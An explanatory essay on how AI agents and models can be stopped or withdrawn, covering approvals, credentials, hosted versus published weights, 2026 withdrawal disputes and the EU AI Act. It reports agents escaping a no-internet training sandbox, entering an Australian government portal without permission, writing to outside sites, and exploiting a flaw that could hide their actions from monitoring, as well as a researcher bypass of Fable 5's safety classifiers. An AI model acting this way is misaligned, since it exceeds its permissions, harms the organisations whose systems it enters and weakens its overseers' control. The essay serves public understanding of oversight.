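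Naming a person in command helps even if she rarely acts. During a handover between two centres, everyone needs to know whose orders to follow, and the code's rule of one master and one place of control makes that clear. But no rule can guarantee that she can always intervene, because any remote link can fail. Her authority is also of little use if 13 other machines are ahead in the queue for her attention.

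A better rule would require the operator to name the person in command and to show how soon a qualified person can take charge of any one machine when many need help at once. The operator would also have to show that the machine can stay safe by itself for longer than that. A ship drifting in open water might stay safe for hours and a drone only for the minutes left in its battery, while a car stopped across a railway line might not be safe at all.

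## Who can stop a software agent?

Unlike a crewed ship or aircraft, a software agent has no commander, and the law rarely makes one named person responsible for it. An AI model pursues the agent's goal step by step. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Several parties can interrupt this cycle, each at a different point.

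### What each party can withdraw

Suppose an employee of a wholesaler asks an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent reads a shared mailbox, checks the company's accounts and drafts reminders, which the employee approves before they go out. Her employer has given the agent credentials (passwords or digital keys) for the mailbox and the accounts. A developer runs the agent's model on its own computers, and an email provider delivers the messages.

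| Party | What it can withdraw | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Approval | One step, or the whole task | Steps the agent may take without asking |
| Business that deploys the agent | Credentials | Access to the systems they open | Access through any other credentials |
| Developer that hosts the model | Access to the model | Every agent that depends on it | Actions already scheduled, and agents that switch to another model |
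| Outside service | The agent's account | Use of that service | Work on all other services |

None of them can bring back a reminder that has already reached a customer.

The user is closest to the work, but someone approving an agent's steps can stop paying attention, just as someone supervising a car can. Checking 200 steps for ten seconds each takes 33 minutes, and the user may soon approve them without reading. If the agent asks only before payments, deletions and outgoing messages, the user can read each request properly. But somebody then has to predict which steps are risky, and even a routine search for information can lead an agent into a system it has no permission to enter.

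The employer can withdraw credentials within minutes if it knows which ones the agent has. This is harder if the agent uses the employee's own login, because closing that login also locks her out. It is better to give the agent separate credentials that expire after an hour unless the employer renews them. A car developer can limit a driving function in the same way.

The model's developer has the widest reach, since withdrawing a model affects every company that uses it. Many users get their agent from an intermediary that builds the tool and buys access to the model from another company. These users can lose the model because of a dispute that doesn't involve them.

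A stalled car can put people in physical danger. Stopping a software agent rarely does, but it may leave work half done. If the agent is moving customer records between two databases, some records could end up in both and others in neither. A careful designer makes the agent work in small batches that a person can finish or undo, which gives it something like a car's minimal risk condition.

### Hosted models and published weights

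Where a model runs determines what its developer can withdraw. Customers of a *hosted* model send requests to computers run by the developer or its cloud partner, so the developer can examine, record or refuse each request.

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, does all three with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. When they block a request, a less capable model answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is capability revocation on a small scale, because one user loses one function for one request. Anthropic set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

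A developer can instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer can stop distributing the weights, but it can't see what people do with existing copies, switch them off or make anyone install a safer version. Users can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Models with published weights can be nearly as capable as some hosted ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, which documents two such models, reports that on its main benchmarks the larger one surpassed the company's o3-mini and approached o4-mini. Both o3-mini and o4-mini were among OpenAI's smaller models, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

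Publishing the weights also protects customers. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives a government order. The hospital can stop the model, as can any cloud company from which it rents computers. But the hospital takes on the monitoring that the developer would otherwise do.

### Three withdrawals and the reasons for them

In 2026, governments and developers withdrew or threatened to withdraw models for very different reasons.

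| What was at stake | Who decided | Stated reason | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 | US government | National security | None | The government lifted its order after 18 days |
| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | Safety | None | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI's models in the coding tool Cursor | OpenAI | Distrust of Cursor's new owner | 76 days | The cutoff never took effect |

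**Claude Fable 5.** On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber defenders. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model.

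Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing access, whereas California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits. A hosted model is easier to stop than a fleet because shutting it down doesn't leave vehicles stranded in traffic. But Anthropic removed access for far more people than the order named, because it didn't know enough about its users to tell which ones the order covered.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow bypass should not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

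Anthropic later tested several less capable models and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series whose developer has generally published the models' weights. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension could not have taken this ability away from the public. Anthropic had an interest in that result, so an independent test would be more convincing.

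Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting past the classifier at least once. Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. As the host, it can also notice repeated attempts and close the account. However, the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests.

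Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would consider how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could obtain the technique. It would help an authority decide whether to suspend a model or have it repaired, provided someone other than the affected developer does the scoring.

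The government also used a less formal approach when it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

OpenAI interrupted some of its research in the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside service although it was supposed to have no live internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

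*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The incident disproved that assumption, so the argument for continuing could not hold until OpenAI had repaired and retested the controls.

OpenAI detected the problem much faster than it stopped the run. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service. A human reviewer started work three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

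OpenAI had announced a stricter procedure in August. Under that procedure, described in Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If those 30 minutes started when the reviewer began work, the run should have stopped within 50 minutes of the breach. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed. OpenAI needs to practise stopping runs as well as detecting trouble.

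OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but disclosed this only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives no separate date for the return of evaluation and other tool use. OpenAI said it had barred internet access and fixed flaws found by teams of agents it had told to try to break out. It also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

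METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

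Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor in August for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November, and would not supply future ones. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The agreement with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

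OpenAI also mentioned its responsibility for how customers use increasingly capable models, but it gave Cursor's users the longest notice the contract allowed, which suggests that it saw no immediate danger. By contrast, it had interrupted its own research at once when it feared for safety.

The decision could also have benefited OpenAI commercially. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that it would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. IDC added that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own access keys. The cutoff would therefore have ended Cursor's own access without taking the models away from everyone who used the tool.

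The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output, and gives the tool access to OpenAI's newest models.

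Neither company published the financial terms, and OpenAI did not explain what had restored its trust. Clubic reports unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing capacity to OpenAI.

Businesses that depend on a hosted model have little protection if the provider withdraws it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's cloud rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. A business can protect itself by testing its agent with a second model in advance and negotiating a notice period long enough to switch.

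### A developer's say in military use

The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected to a developer having this kind of control over its work. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI developer to put models on classified government networks. The department wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

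On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

The department feared that Anthropic could change Claude while the military was using it, to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary. An Anthropic executive replied in a March court filing that the company could not alter or disable Claude once the military was running it.

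Which side is right about remote disabling depends on where the model runs. A developer can withdraw a model that runs in its own cloud. It can't reach a copy on a closed military network, although it can refuse to supply the next version. Restrictions that a developer has trained into the model are part of the weights and work without any connection. Claude could refuse a task in the middle of an operation even if nobody at Anthropic knew about the operation, so cutting the link to the developer removes only part of the department's problem.

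Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. The law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that this term did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She found no articulable reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model, and concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

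On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the matter depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

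The department can therefore keep removing Claude and excluding it from contractors' military work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

The majority's reading could make many developers a supply chain risk, because developers commonly train their models to refuse some tasks. The dissent usefully distinguishes a restriction that the customer knows about from a hidden change that surprises it in the field. The department still has a good reason to want tools that work when it needs them, but it could get them by choosing another supplier, without also barring its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

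OpenAI reached a different arrangement. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company provides its models through the cloud, keeps security-cleared staff involved and retains "full discretion" over its safety measures. That gives OpenAI more technical power to change or withdraw a model than a supplier has over a copy on a closed network. If this description is accurate, the department can tolerate such power in a developer, and its dispute with Anthropic was more about permitted uses and trust than about this power. The contract may limit how OpenAI can use its discretion.

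### An agent in an Australian government portal

A developer can stop an agent only if it knows what the agent is doing. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. It opened public files and some private ones. According to Mediafax, the authorities said that the agent had not reached individuals' personal data and that the portal doesn't handle medical records or individual payments.

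OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity, and informed the Australian government on 10 September.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to its discovery by OpenAI | 54 days |
| From the discovery to the notice to the government | 30 days |
| Total | 84 days |

In the formula for the harm done before a withdrawal, the first 54 days count as time to detect, which faster monitoring might have shortened. During the other 30 days, OpenAI already knew. The government, which runs the portal, was best placed to close the gap and check what else the agent had opened, but it could not use OpenAI's findings until it received them.

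Long detection times also make keeping records more important. If OpenAI had kept its records for only 30 days, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 customers' data, a review on 11 August would have found nothing from 18 June. But keeping records longer exposes more of customers' private work to the developer. One compromise is to keep the contents of conversations briefly but store for a year a list of the outside systems that an agent contacted.

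The user's approval would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because the task was harmless. An employer can limit which websites its employees' agents may contact, but that also makes the agents less useful for research.

The case was one of many. On 5 September, five days before it told Australia, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed another episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. It promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By 23 October, it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A more thorough search produces a higher number, as with companies' crash reports, and the total alone doesn't give a rate.

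### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these powers into legal duties. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The Act mostly does not cover cars approved under the EU's vehicle law, and it does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A button that only closes the window on the user's screen would hardly be enough if an agent had started other tasks elsewhere. The business that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary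 training and authority.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think a system it has released breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the businesses that use it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life.

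Nobody has to comply with these three articles yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Even then, the articles usually wouldn't cover an ordinary agent that searches for information or chases invoices, because its purpose isn't on the list.

The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, half the time OpenAI took to inform Australia. But it defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, severe damage or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Reading some private files on a government portal might not qualify, so the deadline could fail to apply to a similar case in Europe.

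The rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie most agents, matter more for now. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

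This comes closer to the process that Anthropic asked for in June, because the Act states the grounds on which the Commission can intervene, and developers can challenge its decisions in court. A withdrawal would end the use of a hosted model in Europe as soon as the developer blocked access. If the weights were published, it would stop the developer from offering new copies, but the authorities would have to find everyone already running the model and deal with them one at a time.
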